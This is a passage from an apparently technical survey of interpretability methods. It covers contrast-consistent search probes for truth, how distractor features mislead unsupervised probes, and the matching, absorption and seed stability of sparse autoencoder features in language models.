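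CCS starts from yes-no questions and turns each into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which is *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average of

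loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is near 0. For *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Both terms are necessary because a probe could otherwise get zero loss by always outputting 0.5 (without the second term) or always outputting 0 (without the first).

The trained probe sorts the questions into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the more accurate one. This requires labels, although they describe a way to avoid using them in principle.

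CCS answered 71.2 per cent of the questions correctly on average across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent, after an adjustment that made both answers equally frequent, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7 per cent. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the incorrect answers.

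PCA on the differences between paired activations reached 70.1 per cent accuracy without any consistency loss, so the pairs seem to account for most of CCS's success. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, improved CCS's accuracy with a modified loss, but the probes' outputs clustered around 0.5, so it is doubtful that they are probabilities of truth.

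### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency conditions are not specific to truth. Let *h* be any property that a question has (*h* = 1) or lacks (*h* = 0), such as being more than ten words long. Suppose a probe outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its loss on every question is

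[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0 + 0

This is the lowest possible loss, and the probe's prediction, the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, equals *h*. A perfect probe for truth therefore cannot have a lower loss than this probe for length.

Their second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Take any probe and any other way of answering the questions. Wherever the two disagree, replace *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻. The new probe gives the other set of answers and has the same loss, provided that the second term treats outputs near 1 in the same way as outputs near 0. (The original loss does not, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as an unmotivated bias.)

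The theorems prove that such probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can compute them or that training will find them. A probe for question length must give opposite outputs for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, although the question is equally long in both. A linear probe can do this only if the activations have a direction for the combination of length and answer.

To test what CCS finds in practice, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The task was to decide whether a review was positive. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of CCS, PCA and k-means fell to chance, 50 per cent. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the random word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

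In a more realistic test, each prompt stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers caution that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the prompt. Logistic regression with labels still worked well, so the activations contained the sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

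### Replies and later tests

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how a word that appears in both texts of a pair can mislead a probe. Suppose the activations have a component that is +*c* for "Yes" with "Banana" and for "No" with "Shed", and −*c* for the other two combinations. Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation then leaves 2*c* for every question with "Banana" and −2*c* for every question with "Shed". These differences cancel in the overall average, so subtracting the means does not remove them.

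To fix this, they subtract separate means for the banana and shed questions. To find these groups without labels, they average the two activations of each pair and cluster the results. Averaging keeps the effect of the random word, which is the same in both texts, but should cancel the effect of truth, because one text is true and the other false. Within the banana cluster, the unwanted difference is always 2*c*, so subtracting the cluster's means removes it. The difference due to truth remains because its sign changes from question to question.

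In Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy in the random-word test from 53 to 77 per cent for CCS and from 51 to 81 per cent for PCA, compared with 94 per cent for logistic regression. Laurito and colleagues also found that the original problem was often less severe than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In Mistral-7B, only a few ordinary CCS probes followed Alice's opinion.

Clustering did not make the probes robust to changes in the prompt. When the prompt introduced the answers as those of a careful professor, the accuracy of PCA on a set of tricky claims rose from 66 to 79 per cent, with or without clustering, while logistic regression stayed at 81 per cent. Sensitivity to the prompt is a problem because a probe may find what a simulated character believes instead of what the model represents as true. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future methods, since a character's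 beliefs can also be logically consistent.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out a further difficulty with subtracting the means, which arises when one answer is correct more often than the other. Burns and colleagues used equal numbers of questions with each correct answer, which required labels. Suppose truth adds a vector *τ* to the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations when "Yes" is correct, and −*τ* when "No" is correct. If "Yes" is correct for a share *q* of the questions, the variance due to truth is 4*q*(1 − *q*)‖*τ*‖². At *q* = 0.99 this is 4 per cent of its value at *q* = 0.5, and at *q* = 1 it is zero.

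Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with solutions to maths problems. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, as the formula predicts. To the researchers' surprise, both did about as well as with a balanced set, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect.

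They also tested whether the wording of a prompt can direct these methods to a chosen concept. They used political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked for political leaning, all the methods predicted it better than correctness. When the prompt asked for correctness, nearly all still predicted political leaning better. The only exceptions were methods that combined many principal components.

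*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar limit for a method that searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. The method did no better than chance when the concept was not salient to the model, such as a preference for poems that mention the sun.

Other results on truth are mixed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that probes on middle layers, including unsupervised probes, generalised from examples where the model was truthful to examples where it was not. But according to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), CCS usually beat chance at the start of a conversation and usually did worse than chance on questions relevant to a long conversation. Researchers still build on CCS. For example, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying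 Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) proposes measures of how robust a model's latent knowledge is.

### Where the concept enters

A researcher can specify a concept without labels by choosing data in which the concept varies and little else does, imposing a constraint that the concept should satisfy, or describing the concept to the model in words. Most of the methods above combine several of these approaches.

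| Method | Labels | Choice of data | Constraint | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | One per example | Optional balancing | None | None |
| PCA on gender pairs | None | Pairs that differ in gender | None | None |
| Reading vectors | A few, for layer and sign | Paired texts or prompts | None | Concept named in the prompt |
| CCS | For the sign, and to balance the answers | "Yes" and "No" versions of each question | Opposite, confident outputs | The question itself |
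| PCA or a sparse autoencoder on broad text | None | None | Variance or sparsity, whatever the concept | None |

These ways of specifying a concept vary in precision. Well-chosen pairs can be nearly as specific as labels. The constraint in CCS is much weaker, because many features can satisfy it. A description works only if it makes the concept prominent in the activations.

A researcher who switches from studying gender to studying language would change the labels for the difference in means, the pairs for PCA on differences, a word in the prompt for reading vectors, and the questions for CCS. With PCA or a sparse autoencoder on broad text, they would have nothing to change until after training.

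The procedural reading of Naowarat and colleagues' claim therefore holds for PCA and sparse autoencoders trained on broad text, but not for every method without labels. PCA on paired differences uses no labels, yet a researcher can aim it at gender, as they can the five estimators in the comparison. Naowarat and colleagues' four measures could show whether the resulting subspace is as good as the estimators' subspaces.

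Supervised estimators need labels, which nobody can supply for truths that humans cannot check. Researchers could still use an unsupervised method, but without labels it is hard to tell whether the method has found truth or something more prominent. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure to find truth could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

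## Matching discovered features to a given concept afterwards

A sparse autoencoder trained on broad text produces thousands or millions of numbered units. A researcher who wants to study a given concept, such as breakfast, then has to find the units that correspond to it. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. The researcher can start from a unit and work out which concept it responds to, or start from the concept and look for units that respond to it.

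Finding the best unit for a concept and finding the best concept for a unit can give different pairings. If the best available detector for tigers also fires on cars, a search that starts from "tiger" will find it, but someone who starts from the unit may well call it something else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured this disagreement on artificial data made of overlapping clusters. They selected units for each cluster and then checked which cluster those units matched best. When the units selected for one cluster also covered the whole of another, they matched a different cluster best in at least 80 per cent of cases.

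### Reading examples and naming units

The simplest way to interpret a feature is to run the autoencoder over a large collection of texts, sort them by how strongly they activate the feature, and read the ones at the top. *Scaling Monosemanticity* presents each feature with examples from its top 20 texts. For one feature, these examples all mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

That dictionary has 34 million units, far too many for people to examine one by one, so researchers often use a language model to describe them. The model receives the texts that activate a unit most strongly and writes a short description. To test the description, researchers have a model use it to predict which new texts will activate the unit, then compare the predictions with the actual activations. Anyone interested in breakfast can then search the descriptions for "breakfast" or related words.

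Top examples show only what activates a unit most strongly. The unit may respond weakly to other things, and the list contains no texts on which it does not activate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* addressed the weaker responses by sampling texts at many levels of activation and having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each text fitted the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). But such ratings cannot identify texts about breakfast that fail to activate a "breakfast" unit. Finding those requires collecting texts about breakfast first, which means labelling them.

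A description can also pass a test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues studied units that respond to the first letter of a token in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One unit fired on most tokens beginning with "b", but also on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing when it fired scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score (a measure explained below) on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The researchers think such units detect something like "this letter near the start", which few people would think to search for.

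### Precision and recall of a single unit

Suppose that 400 of 10,000 texts are about breakfast. A unit is active on 250 texts, and 200 of those are about breakfast. Its precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is the share of breakfast texts on which it is active:

precision = 200 / 250 = 0.80

recall = 200 / 400 = 0.50

The F1 score combines the two into one number, which is high only if both are high:

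F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.62

Accuracy would be misleading here, because a unit that never fired would be right 96 per cent of the time. This unit is right 97.5 per cent of the time, as it is wrong about 50 texts on which it fires and 200 on which it doesn't.

Precision also depends on the choice of test texts. If we test the same unit on the 400 breakfast texts and only 400 others, we should expect about two false alarms, so its precision rises to 0.99 while its recall stays at 0.50. Someone who read only the unit's top 20 texts might find breakfast in every one and not suspect that the unit misses half of the breakfast texts.

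### Choosing a unit with labels

With labelled texts, a researcher can compute the F1 score of every unit and keep the one with the highest score. But when there are many units, some will fit the labels by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 units that each fire at random on half of all inputs. The chance that a given unit matches all ten labels in a set of ten examples is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so we should expect 65,536 / 1,024 = 64 units to do so. With 20 labels, the expected number falls to 0.06.

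Real units are much sparser than this, so perfect matches by luck are very unlikely. If each unit fires at random on 1 per cent of inputs, the chance that it fires on all five positive examples and none of the five negative ones is about 1 in 10 billion. But weaker matches remain common. About 60 of the 65,536 units would fire on exactly two of the five positive examples and no negative ones, and a researcher could mistake any of them for a precise but incomplete detector. Choosing the unit on one set of labelled examples and measuring its precision and recall on another removes the effect of luck, but the unit may still be detecting something that regularly accompanies the concept.

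Researchers also use sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier on the activations of all the units, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. The units with the largest weights are the candidates for matching the concept. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that a version of sparse probing was the most reliable of the quality measures tested, although it distinguished poorly between variants of the same autoencoder design. A small difference in how well two similar autoencoders match a concept is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

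Baker's method looks for a small set of units instead of a single one. It works on an image generator and starts with the name of an object, such as "horse":

1. Generate images of the object and use a segmentation model to mark where it appears. The marked regions serve as labels.
2. Rank the units by how much larger their share of the total activation is in these regions than in regions showing other objects.
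3. Train classifiers on the top *k* units, and find the smallest *k* for which accuracy is at least 95 per cent of what a classifier using all the units achieves.

This took about 28 trillion arithmetic operations per object, roughly 9,000 times fewer than an earlier method that generates new images to test each choice. To check the result, Baker suppressed the selected units while the generator drew the object. An image classifier then failed to recognise the object in 68 per cent of the images, but it still recognised 99 per cent of other objects drawn with the same units suppressed. The earlier method removed the object in 94 per cent of images.

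### Comparing directions

A researcher who already has a supervised estimate of the concept's direction can look for the unit whose direction is most similar to it. They should compare probe weights with the encoder's rows, since both are reading directions, and a difference in means with the decoder's columns, since both are writing directions.

*A is for Absorption* trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet on activations of Gemma 2 2B, to predict whether a token starts with that letter. For every probe, one or a few sparse autoencoder units had a much higher cosine similarity with it than the rest. Sparse probing gave similar results.

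A low cosine between a probe and its best-matching feature can easily arise by chance. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between a probe and a random direction is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Among 16,384 random directions, the highest cosine would be about 0.08. A best match of 0.1 is therefore barely higher than chance would produce, even though it is five times the typical value.

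### Splitting and absorption

Spelling is a convenient test case because the correct labels are known with certainty. The letter experiments covered hundreds of autoencoders, and the best single units in each classified first letters less well than the probes did. Letter units tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with few active units, and the reverse in those with many.

Feature splitting is part of the explanation. One autoencoder had a unit for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Neither had good recall for the letter in both cases, but a probe using both units did much better than a probe using one. The researchers counted a concept as split whenever adding another unit to the probe raised its F1 score by more than 0.03. This kind of splitting does little harm, because both units are easy to find and it is easy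 to understand which tokens each one misses.

Absorption is harder to notice. In one autoencoder, unit 6510 looked like a detector for tokens starting with "S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such tokens but not on "short", even though the model could spell that word. Unit 1085 fired on variants of "short" instead.

Unit 1085 had also taken over the information about the first letter. Its cosine with the "S" probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main unit's, but on "short" it was about five times as active as the main unit usually is. It therefore added about as much of the "S" direction to the activation as the main unit usually does. Setting unit 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's tendency to answer "S". This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "S" component from the unit's output direction.

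As with French legal text, the sparsity penalty favours a merged direction. On the token "short", one unit pointing along the sum of "starts with S" and "short" incurs a smaller penalty than two separate units, and the reconstruction is equally good. Training keeps the general "starts with S" unit because reconstructing every other "S" word still depends on it, but makes it inactive on "short".

To estimate how common absorption is, the researchers looked at tokens that a probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's units fired. They counted absorption when one unit had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and had a cosine with the probe above 0.025. That threshold is lenient, since about one random direction in nine would pass it, so the main evidence is the unit's effect on the answer. The measure is otherwise conservative, because it misses cases where several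 units share the absorbed letter or where the letter's main unit still fires weakly. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested and was more frequent in larger and sparser ones.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that the absorbing unit always represents a narrower concept, as the unit for "short" does. In one autoencoder, the main unit for "s" missed 682 tokens, and 306 of these activated a unit for the fragment "st". That unit also fired on "estanding", which does not start with "s". Over 99.9 per cent of the absorbing units they examined overlapped with the concept in this way, and about half of these units' tokens started with other letters. A researcher who searched only subtypes of the concept for the missing cases would overlook such units.

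*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) also describes a soft form of absorption in image models. The general unit stays on but weakens as the specific one strengthens, so a "tennis" unit might be least active in the pictures with the clearest tennis racket. Its activation would then not measure how much tennis a picture contains.

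### Concepts without a unit

Sometimes a dictionary has no feature for the given concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) found features for only some of the London boroughs in its largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all when asked. In general, the rarer a concept was in the data, the larger the dictionary had to be to contain a feature for it.

The number of live units grows more slowly than the size of the dictionary. In one study, dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units had 2, 35 and 65 per cent dead units, meaning units that never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live units. Some of the dead units may represent very rare concepts that did not come up in the sample.

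The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 per cent is not captured by the units. A concept represented only in that remainder would have no matching unit.

### Matching several units to one concept

If a concept is split over several units, matching it to a single unit understates how well the dictionary represents it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, therefore match each concept to a small group of units and treat it as present when at least one of them is active. To build the group, they first choose the unit that best fits the labels, weighting precision more than recall. They then set aside the examples that unit covers, choose the unit that best fits the remaining ones, and repeat until the group's F1 score stops improving.

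In a dictionary with no breakfast unit, a porridge unit might fire on 120 of the same 400 breakfast texts and a hash-brown unit on another 100. A coffee unit might fire on 100 more, but also on 40 texts that are not about breakfast. The porridge unit alone has an F1 score of 0.46. Adding the hash-brown unit raises the score to 0.71, and adding the coffee unit raises it to 0.84 despite the false alarms.

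Klotz and colleagues tested how well autoencoder units match given labels in image models, using bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes and everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. Groups of up to three units matched the labels better than single units for every autoencoder design. When they allowed up to 20 units, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. All the autoencoders scored well below linear probes trained with the same labels. The researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size from each result, because larger dictionaries match better by chance.

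They also tested whether the matched units respond to the attribute itself or to something that accompanies it. An image-editing model changed one thing in each picture, such as turning a bird's plain belly into a striped one. The edits produced 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes with and without some object. A unit that detects striped bellies should switch on after the belly is edited.

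A good match with the labels did not guarantee a strong response to edits. For TopK autoencoders on the bird pictures, the match kept improving up to 2,048 units, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Across all the autoencoders trained on scenes, how well a group matched the labels had almost no correlation with its response to edits, though on birds the correlation was positive. A blind check rejected about one in ten of the bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter, but imperfect edits are unlikely to explain why the response fell as dictionaries grew.

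Zhang and colleagues instead combine units by requiring all of them to be active, which helps when each unit is too broad. A ReLU unit fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. In artificial data with one cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU unit had an F1 score of 0.41, while seven units together reached 0.89 because each excluded some of the surrounding clusters.

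On real data, the researchers tested 15 concepts, consisting of ten image classes and five star ratings for reviews. With ReLU autoencoders, a combination of units scored best for 13 of the 15 concepts. When they included TopK autoencoders, a single TopK unit scored best for 12 of the 15. A TopK unit outputs zero whenever enough other units have higher values, which adds boundaries to the region where it is active. The number of units a concept needs therefore depends partly on the autoencoder. It may also be smaller than these results suggest, because the researchers combined the units with the best individual scores rather than searching for the best combination.

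Counting a concept as present when any one of several units is active raises recall and suits a concept that is split across units. Requiring all of them to be active raises precision, but misses more of the concept's examples with each added unit. In both cases the researcher needs labels to choose the group, and the more units they may combine, the more labels they need to rule out a chance match.

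### Concept cones

Instead of comparing activations with labels, one can ask whether a dictionary can rebuild a supervised direction. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, took their supervised directions from concept bottleneck models, which first predict labelled concepts from an image (such as the colour of a bird's wing) and then use those predictions to classify it. The activations of a sparse autoencoder cannot be negative, so its dictionary can only produce vectors that are sums of its directions with non-negative coefficients. These vectors form a cone. For each supervised direction *v*, the researchers looked for coefficients α ≥ 0 that minimise

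‖*v* − α*D*‖² + λ‖α‖₁

where *D* is the dictionary. Coverage is the squared length of the rebuilt vectors divided by that of the originals, and a value near 1 means that the dictionary can rebuild the supervised directions almost completely.

Coverage alone is a poor guide. In a test on the image network ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, a trained autoencoder had a coverage of 0.17 and an untrained one had 0.87. But a linear formula applied to the trained autoencoder's activations explained 71 per cent of the variance in the concept predictions, compared with 32 per cent for the untrained one.

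Coverage can be high without any meaningful match. In two dimensions, for example, the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can produce every vector in the plane with non-negative coefficients, so they cover any concept. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) produce only the vectors between them, even if they are exactly the directions of cat and happy. Random directions are spread out like the first set, so they can also have high coverage.

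Trained dictionaries may also have low coverage because this comparison involves two kinds of direction. The supervised directions are classifier weights, which are reading directions, while the dictionary consists of writing directions. The two can be more than 70 degrees apart for the same concept, so a dictionary could contain the right concept and still fail to rebuild the classifier's weights.

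Rocchi and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough. Besides coverage, they measure whether individual units point in similar directions to the concepts and whether those units are active on the same images. Allowing more active units improved coverage but made individual directions less similar to the concepts, so the dictionary that best rebuilds a concept may not be the best for finding a single unit that matches it.

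### Concepts on curved surfaces

Some concepts have values that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature or the day of the week. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, represents several of these concepts along curves or curved surfaces, called manifolds. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations towards the centre of the "Thursday" ones gradually changed the model's output from Wednesday to Thursday, so the model uses this arrangement.

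A loop lies in a plane, so two directions can in principle describe it, or three if the coefficients cannot be negative. A dictionary could instead have seven units, one for each day of the week. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five designs and measured how many units they needed to rebuild each manifold. The reconstructions kept improving as they used more units, well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. The autoencoders had spread each concept over many partly redundant units, most of which were active on only part of it.

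Calendar years show how this can confuse someone who reads top examples. Many autoencoders had units for the last digit of the year, each firing on one year in ten, and other units for the decade. The model's activations lie along a smooth curve, but a researcher looking for the concept of how recent an event is would find no unit whose activation rises steadily with the year. They might conclude that the model represents years as unrelated labels.

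Units that cover neighbouring stretches of a curve need not have similar output directions, so comparing output directions is not a reliable way to find the members of such a group. Activation patterns were more informative for days, colours and temperatures. The researchers grouped units that fired together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. They still regard this as a workaround, because many units respond to more than one thing, which blurs the groups.

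### Running a steering vector through the autoencoder

Another shortcut, feeding a supervised direction into the encoder to see which units it activates, can give wrong answers. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) computed a steering vector as the difference in means from 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it). They ran this vector and a vector of zeros through the same autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Four of the top five units were the same for both, and the strongest had an activation of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros.

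The cause is the bias that each unit adds to its dot product. Ordinary activations contain a large component that is the same for every text, and training sets the biases to cancel it. Suppose this component gives a dot product of −90 with some unit's encoder row, and the unit's bias is +90. On an ordinary text the two cancel and the unit outputs zero. A steering vector is the difference between two averages, so it lacks this shared component. Its dot product with the row may be close to zero, and the bias of +90 then makes the unit activate strongly. Multiplying the steering vector by ten to give it the length of an ordinary activation doesn't help, because a dot product of zero stays zero when the vector is scaled.

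The second problem is that the steering vector is a difference, so it can have negative parts. Of the units that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2 per cent fired more strongly on the prompts without the desired behaviour. The steering vector should reduce the activation of these units, but the encoder cannot output negative numbers, so it outputs zero for them, as if they were irrelevant.

Negative parts of a steering vector can also produce false positives. Unit 14004 fired on prompts without the behaviour, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Unit 3517 has a cosine of −0.82 with unit 14004, so the steering vector pointed towards unit 3517. The autoencoder's decomposition of the vector therefore included unit 3517, although that unit rarely fired on any of the prompts.

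Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of prompts separately and then subtracting the codes. If a unit's average activation is 2 on the positive prompts and 7 on the negative ones, its entry in the difference is −5, a negative value that the direct method cannot produce. The biases cause no trouble because the encoder receives only ordinary activations. They left testing this method to later work and warned that it introduces the autoencoder's errors twice.

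### What a match allows one to infer

If a unit has high precision and recall on labelled texts that were not used to choose it, one can infer that the layer carries information about the concept in texts of that kind, and that the unit can serve as a detector for it there. Establishing that the unit responds to the concept itself still requires inputs that differ only in that concept, like the edited bird pictures. To find out whether the model uses the unit's direction to produce its output, one has to change the unit and observe the result, as the researchers did with unit 1085 on "short".

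Some matches pass such a test. Baker chose groups of units for an object named in advance, and these groups removed that object from most images and left nearly all others recognisable. This rules out the strongest reading of the claim by Naowarat and colleagues, that nobody can use discovered features to analyse a given concept, even after discovering them. It does not affect the procedural reading, since Baker needed labels to choose the units.

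A partial match often supports inferences in one direction only. The breakfast unit has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.50. When it fires, the probability that the text is about breakfast rises from 4 to 80 per cent, but when it does not fire, the probability falls only from 4 to about 2 per cent. Such a unit can help to find examples of a concept but cannot establish that a text is free of it, which is what someone monitoring a model for deception would want. If a broad unit with high recall and low precision does not fire, that is good evidence that the concept is absent, but its activations need a second check.

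A model may represent a concept even when no matching feature is found, because the search covers only one dictionary for one layer. The concept may be too rare for a dictionary of that size, split across several features or absorbed into others, spread along a curve, or part of what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The labels may also describe something slightly different from what the model represents, and a concept that nobody has labelled cannot be matched this way.

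The next step after a failed search is to train a probe on the activations themselves. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information and the dictionary has missed it, as unit 6510 missed "short". If the probe fails too, the model may still represent the concept in another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Asking the model directly can also help, as with the London boroughs.

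## Whether discovered features are stable and more than artefacts

A unit that matches a given concept is of little use if retraining the autoencoder makes it disappear. The match also means little if an autoencoder with partly random weights would have produced a match nearly as good. Researchers have looked for both problems.

### Training again with another seed

An autoencoder's weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the language model Pythia-160M that differed only in their seed. Both had 32,768 units and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The order of the units is arbitrary, so the researchers paired the units of one autoencoder with those of the other to maximise their average cosine similarity. They did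 this once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder columns. A unit counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42 per cent of the units were shared between autoencoders trained with different random seeds. For autoencoders with about 131,000 units on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. The exact threshold for counting a unit as shared matters fairly little, because most units' closest matches were either close or unrelated. Among nine autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the units in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

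Units that the two autoencoders did not share had less accurate descriptions on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The unit paired with it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to short fragments inside longer words. Someone studying legal citations could therefore have found a suitable unit with only one of the two seeds.

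The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added units or let more of them be active, and rose with longer training. It was higher with an L1 penalty than with TopK. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same difference on GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 units. They called a unit unstable if a similar decoder column appeared in at most 5 per cent of the other runs. With an L1 penalty, fewer than 1 per cent of the units were unstable, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for TopK. But the L1 autoencoders reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83 per cent of the variance with about 60 active units, against 89 per cent for TopK.

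In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders. About 52 per cent of the units reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable. Setting the unstable units to zero barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable units as stable ones to compensate for their lower activity. The unstable units also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable units. More training reduced the share of unstable units only up to a point, and it was still about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

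Unstable units may still reflect real structure. Their decoder columns were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable units, and these dimensions were nearly the same for every seed. Suppose that several related features lie in one plane. Any two perpendicular axes span the plane, so one run might return axes at 0 and 90 degrees and another at 30 and 120 degrees, with only the plane in common. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data that had 80 features in general position and 20 in a shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If a given concept lies in such a region, researchers can still use labels to find its direction, even though no single unit reliably picks it out.

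### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would contain every feature and break each one down as far as possible. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 units.

To find out what the smaller dictionaries lacked, they inserted units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Units with a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to make the reconstruction worse, because it contained the same information twice. Units without a close counterpart tended to improve it, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 units had one for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest units in the 768-unit dictionary had cosine similarities of about 0.3 with it. On texts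 where the "make sure" unit was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

To find out whether the units of a large dictionary can be broken down, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 units, on the 49,152 decoder columns of the first. It used about four units for each column. It split the column for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right unit from five options 73 per cent of the time. The decomposition explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the columns.

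Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose, and recommend trying several for each task. Dictionary size therefore affects whether a given concept has its own unit or is mixed into units for narrower concepts.

### A test with known features

Two runs can agree and both be wrong, so it helps to test autoencoders on data whose true features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 present in each activation. The autoencoders were given the correct number of units and the correct average number of active ones.

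In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features were present in about 6 per cent of the activations and the rarest in a few per million. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. With BatchTopK, for instance, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a unit whose cosine similarity to them was above 0.8. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the features that generated the data.

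How badly autoencoders do depends on the artificial data. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, ran a similar test with 768 dimensions and equally common features. The directions that TopK learned had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true ones when there were 3,072 features, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288. Nobody knows which of these settings is closer to a real language model.

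### Partly random autoencoders

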